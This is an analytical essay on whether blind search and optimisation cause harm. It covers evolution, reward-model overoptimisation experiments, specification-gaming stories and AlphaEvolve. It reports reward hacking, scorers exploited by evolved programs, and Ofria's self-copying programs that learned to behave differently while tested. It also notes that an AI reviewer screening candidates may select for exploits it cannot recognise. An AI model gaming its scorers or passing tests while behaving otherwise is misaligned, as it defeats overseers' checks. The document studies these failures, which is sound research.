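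Michael Baym and colleagues (2016) built a plate 120 centimetres long on which evolution could be seen with the naked eye. It had no antibiotic at the two ends and bands of increasing concentration towards the middle. Bacteria spread until they reached a band that killed them, and stopped until a mutant appeared that could grow there. In about eleven days they reached the middle, where the dose was roughly a thousand times what would have stopped their ancestors. They could not adapt to the highest doses without the bands in between. The most resistant mutants were not always at the front, because some arose behind it and were trapped by less resistant neighbours that had already taken the space.

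Outside the laboratory, this search produces antibiotic-resistant bacteria that kill people. A large international study in *The Lancet* (2024) estimated that antibiotic resistance contributed to 4.71 million deaths in 2021 and directly caused 1.14 million of them, meaning that those deaths would not have happened if the same infections had been treatable. The study forecast that resistance would directly cause more than 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050.

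Antibiotic resistance is strong evidence that a search can do serious harm without any intent. Selection favours bacteria that survive penicillin, regardless of what happens to the patient. The search also takes place in the world, so nobody has the chance to inspect its results and reject them before they take effect.

Evolution is weaker evidence that more search power means more danger. Some kinds of antibiotic resistance need only one particular mutation out of about 14 million, a 24-bit result that bacteria find easily. The harm is large because the bacteria are already inside people. Most of what evolution finds is also harmless to humans. Bartlett and colleagues (2022) listed 1,513 species of bacteria known to infect people, out of more than 20,000 with formal names. That is about 7%, and the true share is probably much smaller, since doctors look hard for the dangerous species. This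 share is little guide to how often plans for difficult goals would be harmful, because soil bacteria never competed for anything people needed.

### A product that ignores the criterion

Selection for leaving descendants also produced human beings, who use contraception. According to the United Nations, more than half of all countries now have birth rates too low to keep their populations constant without immigration. Many people in these countries are healthy and well fed and could have several more children. They understand how genes spread, but most of them don't care about spreading their own.

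*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. For most of human history, people who enjoyed sex and looked after their babies left more descendants than people who didn't. The enjoyment was enough to lead them to have children, so a wish to spread their genes would have added little. People later invented contraceptives, which let them enjoy sex without having children.

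A search can select for one thing and produce something that pursues another. Hubinger and his colleagues raised this possibility about neural networks. Such a mismatch would matter to the people who train a network because, unlike evolution, they have intentions about what it should pursue.

Human evolution also suggests that a search can produce far more capability than the effort involved would lead us to expect. Worden estimates that animal brains have gained at most about 10 million bits of design over 100 million generations. At the same rate, the roughly 100,000 generations in which the human brain grew quickly would have added about 10,000 bits, or a thousandth of the total. Worden concludes that people got larger brains with very little new design. The figure relies on his disputed limit, but such a short period seems unlikely to have added a large share of the total.

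The mismatch may be temporary. If the wish for a large family is partly inherited, people who have it will become more common, and selection will eventually close the gap. But that would take many generations, and contraceptives spread around the world in about two. If the products of a search change their own surroundings quickly, slow correction can't keep up.

The engineer Jacob Cannell (2023) denies that there is much of a mismatch. He argues that humans are hugely successful by evolution's standard, since their breeding population was perhaps 10,000 at one time in the last 200,000 years and there are now more than eight billion of them. This is a fair point about the past, and anyone who cites contraception should mention it. It is less reassuring about the future, because most of the growth came while sex and having children were still closely linked, and birth rates have fallen wherever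 people gained the means to separate them.

### Whether evolution optimises anything

All this assumes that evolution optimises, which some biologists have doubted. In a 1979 paper, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared living things to St Mark's Basilica in Venice, whose dome rests on arches with mosaic-covered triangular spaces between them. The spaces are a by-product of setting a dome on arches, though a visitor might think the architect designed them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of explaining every trait as an adaptation when many are by-products, accidents or leftovers from an ancestor.

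Gould and Lewontin warned against inferring a purpose from a single trait, much as Filan warned against treating a bottle cap as an optimiser. But Gould and Lewontin didn't deny that selection produced eyes, which have a lens, an iris and a retina in the right places and so aren't a by-product of selection for other traits.

A more technical debate is whether selection maximises fitness. R. A. Fisher proved in 1930 that selection by itself always tends to raise average fitness, at a rate that depends on how much inherited fitness varies. The theorem leaves out all other simultaneous influences, such as changes in the environment and the effects of other organisms. Sexual reproduction can also keep a population from reaching its highest possible average fitness. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none. But when two people with one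 copy have children, on average a quarter of the children inherit two copies, which cause a serious disease, and another quarter inherit none. A population therefore can't continue to consist entirely of people with one copy.

Sometimes evolution has no direction. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively (1996) studied lizards in California whose males come in three kinds. Orange-throated males take territory from blue ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to their mates, and blue males guard their mates too closely for the yellow ones to succeed. Each kind becomes common and then loses to the next. Yudkowsky accepts that a process isn't optimising while it cycles like this.

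Biologists and philosophers still disagree about when organisms can rightly be said to behave as if they were maximising something. The argument about dangerous search needs only the weaker claim that selection often produces states that would be extremely improbable without it, which nobody in the debate disputes. The lizards show, however, that the selection criterion can depend on what the rest of the population is doing, so strong selection may continue without lasting progress.

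### Whether the comparison extends to machine learning

Quintin Pope, who rejected the comparison between training and random sampling, also thinks people draw the wrong lessons from evolution. He points out that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by adjusting genomes, which build a brain and a system of rewards. The brain then learns its values from experience. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network itself. Pope thinks the closest biological counterpart to training, if it has one, is the learning a person does in one lifetime.

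He adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected them for pursuing it. But a language model learns about human values from a huge amount of text, and its trainers can reward it for acting on them. Similarly, evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, but engineers who see a system doing something unwanted can train it not to.

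These differences make the human case a poor basis for predicting how often training will go wrong, but they don't remove the worry altogether. People who understand genetics still use contraception, so having a concept isn't the same as caring about it. Pope could answer that selection has hardly had time to act on people who understand genetics, whereas trainers can start correcting a system at once. But trainers can correct only what they notice, and a system may meet its equivalent of contraception after training, when it is doing work that nobody can easily check.

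Pope disputes a second lesson. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly by evolutionary standards, and some writers expect AI to make a similar jump. Pope attributes the human jump to the fact that almost everything our ancestors learned used to die with them. Once language let people pass knowledge on, it could build up over thousands of years while genomes barely changed. AI training has no such loss to eliminate, since developers already keep what a network has learned and train it on what others have written. This explanation of the size of the human jump is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a jump with some other cause, such as AI systems taking over much of the work of improving AI.

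Evolution is best treated as an example showing that a search can produce another searcher. We can't estimate how often this happens, because we know of only one case of evolution, in which one kind of learner, humans, took over the planet.

### Whether dangerous speed needs intelligence

Blind search can be dangerous on timescales people care about, even if evolution took billions of years to do what engineers do in decades. The bacteria on Baym's plate evolved resistance in eleven days, because there are a great many of them and each generation lasts well under an hour. Blind search has also often been faster than the intelligent search for new drugs. Developing a new antibiotic usually takes more than ten years, and resistance has often appeared within a few years of a drug's release.

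Evolution is slow in nature for two reasons. A computer can partly remove both, and doing so does not turn the search into an agent. The first reason is that each test takes a lifetime, whereas a program can test millions of candidates in a second if it has a model to test them in. The second is that the feedback is very poor. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business for years, making millions of decisions, and learning only whether the business went bankrupt. An animal's early death doesn't show which of its genes was to blame. Training a neural network gives much richer feedback, because each error yields a separate correction for every parameter.

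Both improvements still depend on people who understand the problem well enough to build the model or the score, as the engineers behind the simulated robot did. A computer can run the weasel program in a fraction of a second only because Dawkins had already entered the target phrase.

Faster testing hardly helps when partial solutions bring no benefit. A particular set of twenty mutations would arise together in *E. coli* only once in about 10^210 cell divisions. Blind trial and error on any computer would be just as unlikely to find a plan that achieves nothing until all twenty of its parts are right. Finding such a plan would require prior information about which parts belong together.

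## Experiments that vary the amount of search

It is easy to vary the amount of search with a language model. A researcher can draw ten answers to a question or ten thousand, keep the one with the highest score, and check whether the extra search led to a better answer. Nobody can do the same with evolution by rerunning the history of life with ten times as many organisms.

### Best-of-n sampling

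The usual method is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a *reward model* trained to predict people's preferences scores each one, and a short program returns the highest-scoring answer. This is the blind search whose power grows by one bit each time n doubles. It involves no agent, since the language model writes each answer without access to the others or their scores, and the program only compares n numbers.

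Researchers measure the amount of search by how far it moves the answers from the model's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the two is

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. To derive this, let u be the fraction of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The winner among n answers has the density n·u^(n−1), because any of the n could win and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners. That logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for a winner. The formula gives 0 for a single answer, 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

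### Where the true score peaks

The best-known experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They used this model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices in 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they selected answers by each proxy's scores and looked up the true scores of those answers.

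As the search grew, the true score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the true score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how strongly further search works against it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the results afterwards.

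The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the true score is α²/4β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. The peak then comes at about 150 answers, with a true score one standard deviation above the average ordinary answer. Beyond the peak, the true score declines slowly, and the gain disappears only when n reaches about 24 million.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, which means the true score peaks after more search and at a higher value. If β fell from 0.25 to one sixth in the example, the peak would move from 150 answers to 22,000, and the true score there would rise from 1 to 1.5. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

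Gao and colleagues found little sign that using a more capable language model leads to more exploitation of the proxy's mistakes. When they replaced their 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. The larger model gained less from selection because its ordinary answers were better to begin with. They compared only two sizes, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

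Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and fall. It changes the language model itself in small steps, and it needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or damage. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when measured against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early.

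The theorems on imperfect criteria imply that the true score could not have fallen if the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues suspect that the proxies learned rules that hold only for ordinary answers. For example, if longer answers are usually better, a proxy may learn to reward length, and a large enough search would then return answers that are mostly padding. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. Gao and colleagues suggest collecting fresh comparisons as the answers change, and calculate from their formula that this should delay the decline.

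The experiment measures only the difference between a small reward model and a large one. The large one is an imperfect guide to what people want, and a search might exploit its errors too. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n the average true score can change direction at most once as n grows. They call over-optimisation inevitable, which is too strong because their theorem also allows the true score to keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

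In one of their experiments, the proxy was perfect except among its top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, best-of-n did noticeably worse than a more cautious method from about n = 50. This is because a single answer has a 5% chance of being in the faulty region, but the highest-scoring of 50 answers has a 92% chance. A proxy that is reliable on 95% of answers can therefore be unreliable on nearly all the answers that a search returns.

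They also trained small proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the true score showed the familiar rise and fall. When a proxy disagreed with the true score throughout, it was best not to select among the answers at all.

Their main remedy is *soft best-of-n*. The program picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × proxy score), instead of always taking the top one. With λ = 1, an answer that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. At the best λ, a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher true score among the answers picked. With a well-chosen λ, selection reached roughly the peak true score and avoided the later fall. But calculating that λ requires true scores for a sample of answers, and the proxy is used because true scores are hard to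 get.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured quality more concretely, by whether the answer was correct. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question in three collections: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH-Hard). A reward model then picked one answer to each question.

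Their remedy, caution, trains a small network to predict part of the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so its error shows how unusual an answer is. The program subtracts this error from each answer's score before choosing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of n, then at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
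|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the reasoning puzzles, searching too far eliminated nine tenths of the correct answers. Caution prevented most of the loss on arithmetic and about half of it on the puzzles. The last column shows "caution alone", which ignores the reward model's score and returns the most typical answer. This worked best on both of the harder collections, so the most effective remedy there was to stop using the faulty score.

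Yu and colleagues compare caution with an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original. That method has strong theoretical guarantees, but they consider it too conservative because it penalises unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Block worked on both methods, so the criticism comes partly from someone who worked on the earlier one.

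A better proxy should allow more search, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, try to work out how much. In their theory, the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The average gain from selection can be no more than

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the amount of search or the information in the proxy, sets the limit. If 1% of answers are relevant, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 2.3 standard deviations, however many answers the search tests. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.2.

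The test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true scores, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true score achievable with each proxy rose very slowly with the amount of data, much as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M accounted for 99.2% of the variation, and the plain logarithm for 99.0%. The results are therefore good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but they don't settle the exact formula. The formula also gives only a ceiling on the gain, and doesn't predict how far the true score falls if the search continues past the peak.

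### Lower scores and physical harm

In all these experiments, the harm is a lower score or a wrong answer. Nobody acted on the answers, and the researchers didn't count how many would have been dangerous. The results support the part of step 3 that concerns faulty criteria, since stronger search made the faults matter more. They don't test whether harmful means, such as seizing resources, are often effective, because padding an answer isn't harmful in that way.

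Best-of-n can also return only answers that the language model has written, so it can make any kind of answer at most n times as common. If a model writes a seriously dangerous plan once in a billion answers, the best of 60,000 will be such a plan at most six times in 100,000, even if the reward model gives dangerous plans the highest possible score. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of what a search through all possible plans would find. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because it changes what the model usually writes.

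*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines physical safety in simulated robots. A network turned camera images and instructions into arm movements, proposing between 1 and 75 short movements at each decision. A simulator predicted the effect of each movement, and a program chose the one with the best combined score for task progress and safety. Safety meant gripping objects properly and not hitting obstacles or simulated human hands.

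The researchers then put errors into the simulator that made the predictions. They gave it wrong positions for objects, or an arm that responded too strongly or too weakly. Over all 60 tasks, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 had these effects:

| Simulator | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Faulty | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |

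So even with a faulty simulator, more search made the robots slightly safer on average, though much less so than with an accurate one. The alarming results come from particular groups of tasks, which Khattar and colleagues chose because they showed the effect most clearly. In one group involving people, with 50 attempts at each setting, going from 30 candidates to 75 reduced safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to move a banana, it finished the task every time, but violations rose from 4 out of 10 attempts with 5 candidates to 8 out of 10 with 50. Both samples are small, and the difference in the first group could easily be chance.

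The researchers also tried a safety filter, which rejected every movement that the simulator predicted would cause a violation. The filter let through an unsafe movement at 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates and at 161 when there were 75. A larger pool contains more movements that look safe and make good progress but are dangerous. Part of the increase may arise because the count excludes decisions with no apparently safe candidate, which are more common with small pools. But the filter clearly has the same weakness as a reviewer who can report only whether a plan looks safe.

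No remedy worked for every kind of error. Soft selection helped when the simulated arm responded wrongly, reducing violations from 7.8% to 5.2% with 75 candidates and an arm that responded too weakly. It helped less when the object positions were wrong. Changing the relative weights of safety and progress greatly improved the results in the group involving people, but made them worse overall for the arm that responded too weakly.

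### When a program can check the answer

This over-optimisation should not happen if the criterion is exact, as it is for formal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems that Paul Erdős had posed or made popular. The systems had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a formal language for proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose ones that would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them.

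Unlike best-of-n, these systems were agents that ran programs, consulted a library of papers and delegated work to copies of themselves, so the amount of search is easiest to measure by its cost in dollars. Each system had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at costs of $218 and $247. Four other systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none with the same limits.

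The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. The original run cost "roughly $20,000", so at face value, spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions.

The smaller figure is too low, however. It matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but according to a footnote in the paper, the meter used an older model's prices, and attempts that reached the limit really cost $545 to $572. The run therefore probably cost about $37,000. It also solved a third problem, for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score because the cost exceeded $300. On these figures, spending about six times as much increased the number of solutions from three to five.

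The benefit of extra attempts varied greatly between problems. Astra solved one in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271, and another in all four. It solved each of two others only once in three attempts. If the chance of success is one in three, a single attempt will usually fail, but at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. On 56 of the remaining problems, 172 completed attempts produced no solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the additional attempts were not systematic. Budgets, set-ups and numbers of attempts varied, so the results show that more search found more solutions but not how quickly the returns diminish.

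By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks them. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The count can't be used to separate the effect of more search from that of better models, because it includes solutions by anyone, using any method and at any cost.

A wrong proof fails the check, so it can't displace a correct one the way a padded answer can displace a good one. Extra attempts may waste money, but they don't make the accepted result worse as long as the system can't fool the checker. In the Erdős experiment, the checker ran separately from the system being tested and accepted a proof only if it proved exactly the original statement and used only standard axioms.

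The checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. An AI system translated 18 of the 68 statements into Lean. Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI warned that errors might remain and sought further expert review. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a case from an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word that can have three meanings there. The agent correctly disproved the statement under one meaning and correctly proved it under another, but the problem is still open under the third.

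## Reports of what automated searches have found

Engineers who use automated search have long known that a formal criterion can differ from what its author intended, and since the 1990s they have described projects in which a search met its criterion in a way nobody expected. These case reports are weaker evidence than experiments because people tend to write up only striking results. But they cover searches that nobody has studied in a controlled way, including one for poisons.

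### Two evolved circuits

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, let an evolutionary search wire up 100 cells in a corner of a real chip. A string of 1,800 bits set the connections and the job of each cell, which allows about 10^542 different circuits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two. It had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacted at least 20,000 times faster than either tone repeats. Many people thought the task impossible.

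The search bred 50 circuits at a time for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests of five seconds each. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best put out a constant five volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After two or three weeks, while Thompson was busy with another project, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Earlier attempts had failed with a cruder score, which recorded only whether the output was high or low and so gave little credit for small improvements.

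The finished circuit needed only 32 of the cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson froze them. He suspected they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Designers normally rule out such effects because they make a circuit too hard to analyse, but the criterion depended only on voltages.

It didn't cover temperature either. The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened all the laboratory windows on a cool evening. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) adds that the circuit relied on peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson expected this, but his paper reports a milder test, in which he moved the final population to a different region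 of the same chip. The former best circuit scored about 7% lower there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance.

A second search was meant to build an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Bird and Layzell (2002) explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the search could connect ten transistors in many different ways. Random networks almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave the search no partial successes to improve. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise.

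Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and they seem to have amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The signals only had to stay steady for the two milliseconds of a test. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

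These results complicate the idea that a search is safe if its state space is closed. Thompson's search could output only 1,800 bits, but the effects of those bits included whatever the silicon did. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the experimenter decides in advance how a simulated circuit can interact with its surroundings.

### Stories from digital evolution

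Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures for accounts of results that surprised them, and published 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions. In many of the stories, the selection criterion omitted something the researchers wanted.

One search bred simulated creatures to jump. It first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced motionless towers. The experimenter changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The search then produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. These creatures scored nearly ten times better without ever jumping. The new score ruled out one kind of bad solution but left others, as happened with the wishes made to the Outcome Pump.

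In 1997 Feldt used a simulator to evolve control software for a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. Programs scored highly if they stopped a plane without straining the aircraft or the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They braked with a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero. On a real carrier, such a controller could have killed the pilot, which would have made it the most dangerous of these results.

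Another search found a way to win by crashing its opponents. In a student competition that same year, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed. Like a chess program, the player could output only moves, but this move did damage outside the game. The tactic survived because it won games, although nothing in the player represented the other computers.

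A program called GenProg repaired faulty software by evolution, scoring each candidate by the tests it passed. Given a sorting program to fix, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because nothing in an empty list is out of order. In another project, the score depended on how closely the output matched some target files. One candidate deleted the files, which gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. The distinction between testing in a model and testing in the world is less clear for this search, because testing a candidate meant running it, and the damage was done before anybody had read the candidate.

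Charles Ofria's case is the most relevant to the fear of systems that behave well only during tests. He wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose. The isolated test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs random, but the programs evolved to do the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking each lineage in the main population and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

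No program in that population planned to deceive the experimenter. The test removed every program that copied itself quickly while being tested, so the only fast copiers left were those that didn't copy quickly during the test. A program can therefore pass a safety test and behave differently afterwards without being an agent. In this case, it took many rounds of the same test, whereas an agent that understood the test might pass it on the first attempt.

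Other stories in the collection show that a strange solution is often a good one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting smooth steering. Many robots spun their way there instead. Spinning solutions filled an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers, while smooth steering needed a delicate balance and filled very little of it. The spinning robots also worked better at high speed and got stuck in corners less often. Most of the successful controllers were ones no designer would have chosen, and they did no harm.

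### A drug search with its criterion reversed

In the drug-design case, people deliberately searched for harmful results. A company that uses software to search for medicines had to give a talk on how others might misuse such tools. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers reversed one part of the search criterion, so that the software rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including known weapons and some new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

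Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) published the result as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They had spent decades trying to improve health with computers, and they wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". They asked developers to control who can use such models.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, points out that the exercise showed how easily people can redirect such a search, but did not show that the new molecules are toxic, since nobody tested them. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) thinks the alarm is unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical weapons. That is a fair reason to doubt that new candidates would add much to the danger, but it doesn't address the worry that people can so easily redirect a search built for medicine.

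The case is good evidence that a search can propose harmful things without having desires. It doesn't show how often harmful results turn up when nobody asks for them, because this search was selecting for harm. It fits Nielsen's argument about misuse better than the claim that hard goals have harmful solutions.

### Language models that propose programs

The best-known current system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced. It evolves computer programs, but a language model supplies the mutations. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop, which runs roughly like this:

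1. Somebody writes a description of the problem, a simple program to start from, and a scorer, which is another program that runs candidates and rates them.
2. The system picks some of the stored programs and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models suggest changes.
4. The scorer runs and rates the changed programs.
5. The system stores the best of those that work correctly and returns to step 2.

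It also deliberately keeps some variety, for example by storing good programs of different lengths, which makes it less likely to get stuck.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, but here a language model proposes the mutations. The model has learned from a great deal of existing code, so its suggestions usually make some sense, and testing one is much more useful than testing a random change. It is hard to say how much more useful, because the announcement doesn't give the number of programs the system tried.

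Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, which Google DeepMind announced as the first improvement in that setting since 1969. It also set a new record by arranging 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that all of them touch one central sphere. Others can check results like these without relying on the search that produced them.

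Other results went straight into use. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. A faster piece of code cut the training time of Gemini, the model that drives the search, by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports a 30% reduction in one kind of DNA-sequencing error, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls one of AlphaEvolve's chip designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of its processors. All these figures come from Google, which had good reason to choose flattering ones.

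Such searches are now widely available. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), two Google Cloud managers, announced a limited release of AlphaEvolve, and Google Cloud made it generally available to customers in July 2026. Several open-source versions also exist. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

Google calls AlphaEvolve an agent, but by the definition used so far it is a borderline case. Its language model receives the goal and suggests changes with some basis for expecting them to help, which is close to choosing actions by their expected effects. But the model's only action is to write code, and a simple procedure selects which code to keep.

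### Flaws in the scorer

Such systems have found flaws in their scorers even when given the goal. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two cases from one project. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to write programs that decide what a language model should drop from its working memory when space runs short. The scorer did not check whether a program had kept the right number of items. The search found a "no-op", a change that does nothing, which presumably let a program keep items it should have dropped. The researchers added the missing check, corrected the programs and tested them again.

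In the project's other case, the program the researchers wanted appeared at iteration 1,073. The search later discarded it, and the program at iteration 1,264 exploited the scorer instead. The researchers went back and reported the earlier program. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, though nobody in this project was looking for it. Ordinary software design was partly to blame, since the standard instructions didn't specify which parts of the code the language model could change, and OpenEvolve didn't enforce the limit.

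A false winner does more damage in an evolving population than in best-of-n, because it has offspring. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such program can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Thompson's rule for choosing parents shows how fast this can happen. His top-ranked circuit had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. If a false winner and its descendants fill a share x of the population and hold the top places, their share in the next generation is

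2x − x²

If they started as one program in 50, then without mutation they would make up about 92% of the population after seven generations and over 99% after eight.

That paper's remedy is to have a separate AI agent read each candidate's code and bar any candidate that exploits the scorer from becoming a parent. This should catch crude tricks. But the search will then favour candidates whose exploits the agent can't recognise, just as Ofria's test favoured programs that copied slowly only while he was testing them.

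Fixing the search criterion can also take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

### What gets reported

None of these reports shows how common such results are. Lehman and colleagues call their collection a "greatest hits" and suggest surveying researchers to find out how often evolution surprises them. They also note that scientific papers usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so most exploited criteria never appear in print. The record therefore exaggerates how strange the typical run is, and probably understates how many flawed criteria people have had to repair.

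The oscillator experiment is unusual because its results put an upper limit on how often the search produced an unintended solution. Half of its runs produced what Layzell wanted, so at most half ended with something like a radio. Google DeepMind's figures of 75% and 20% show how often its search succeeded, but not how often it exploited the scorer.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, update the collection with 26 stories, 16 of them previously unpublished. They conclude that large language models haven't removed these failures and can make them worse. They mostly leave out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, which makes the stories more representative of ordinary research. But they too chose stories because they were surprising, and several are successes, such as a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that professional players at first took for an operator's mistake.

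### The intrusions of July 2026

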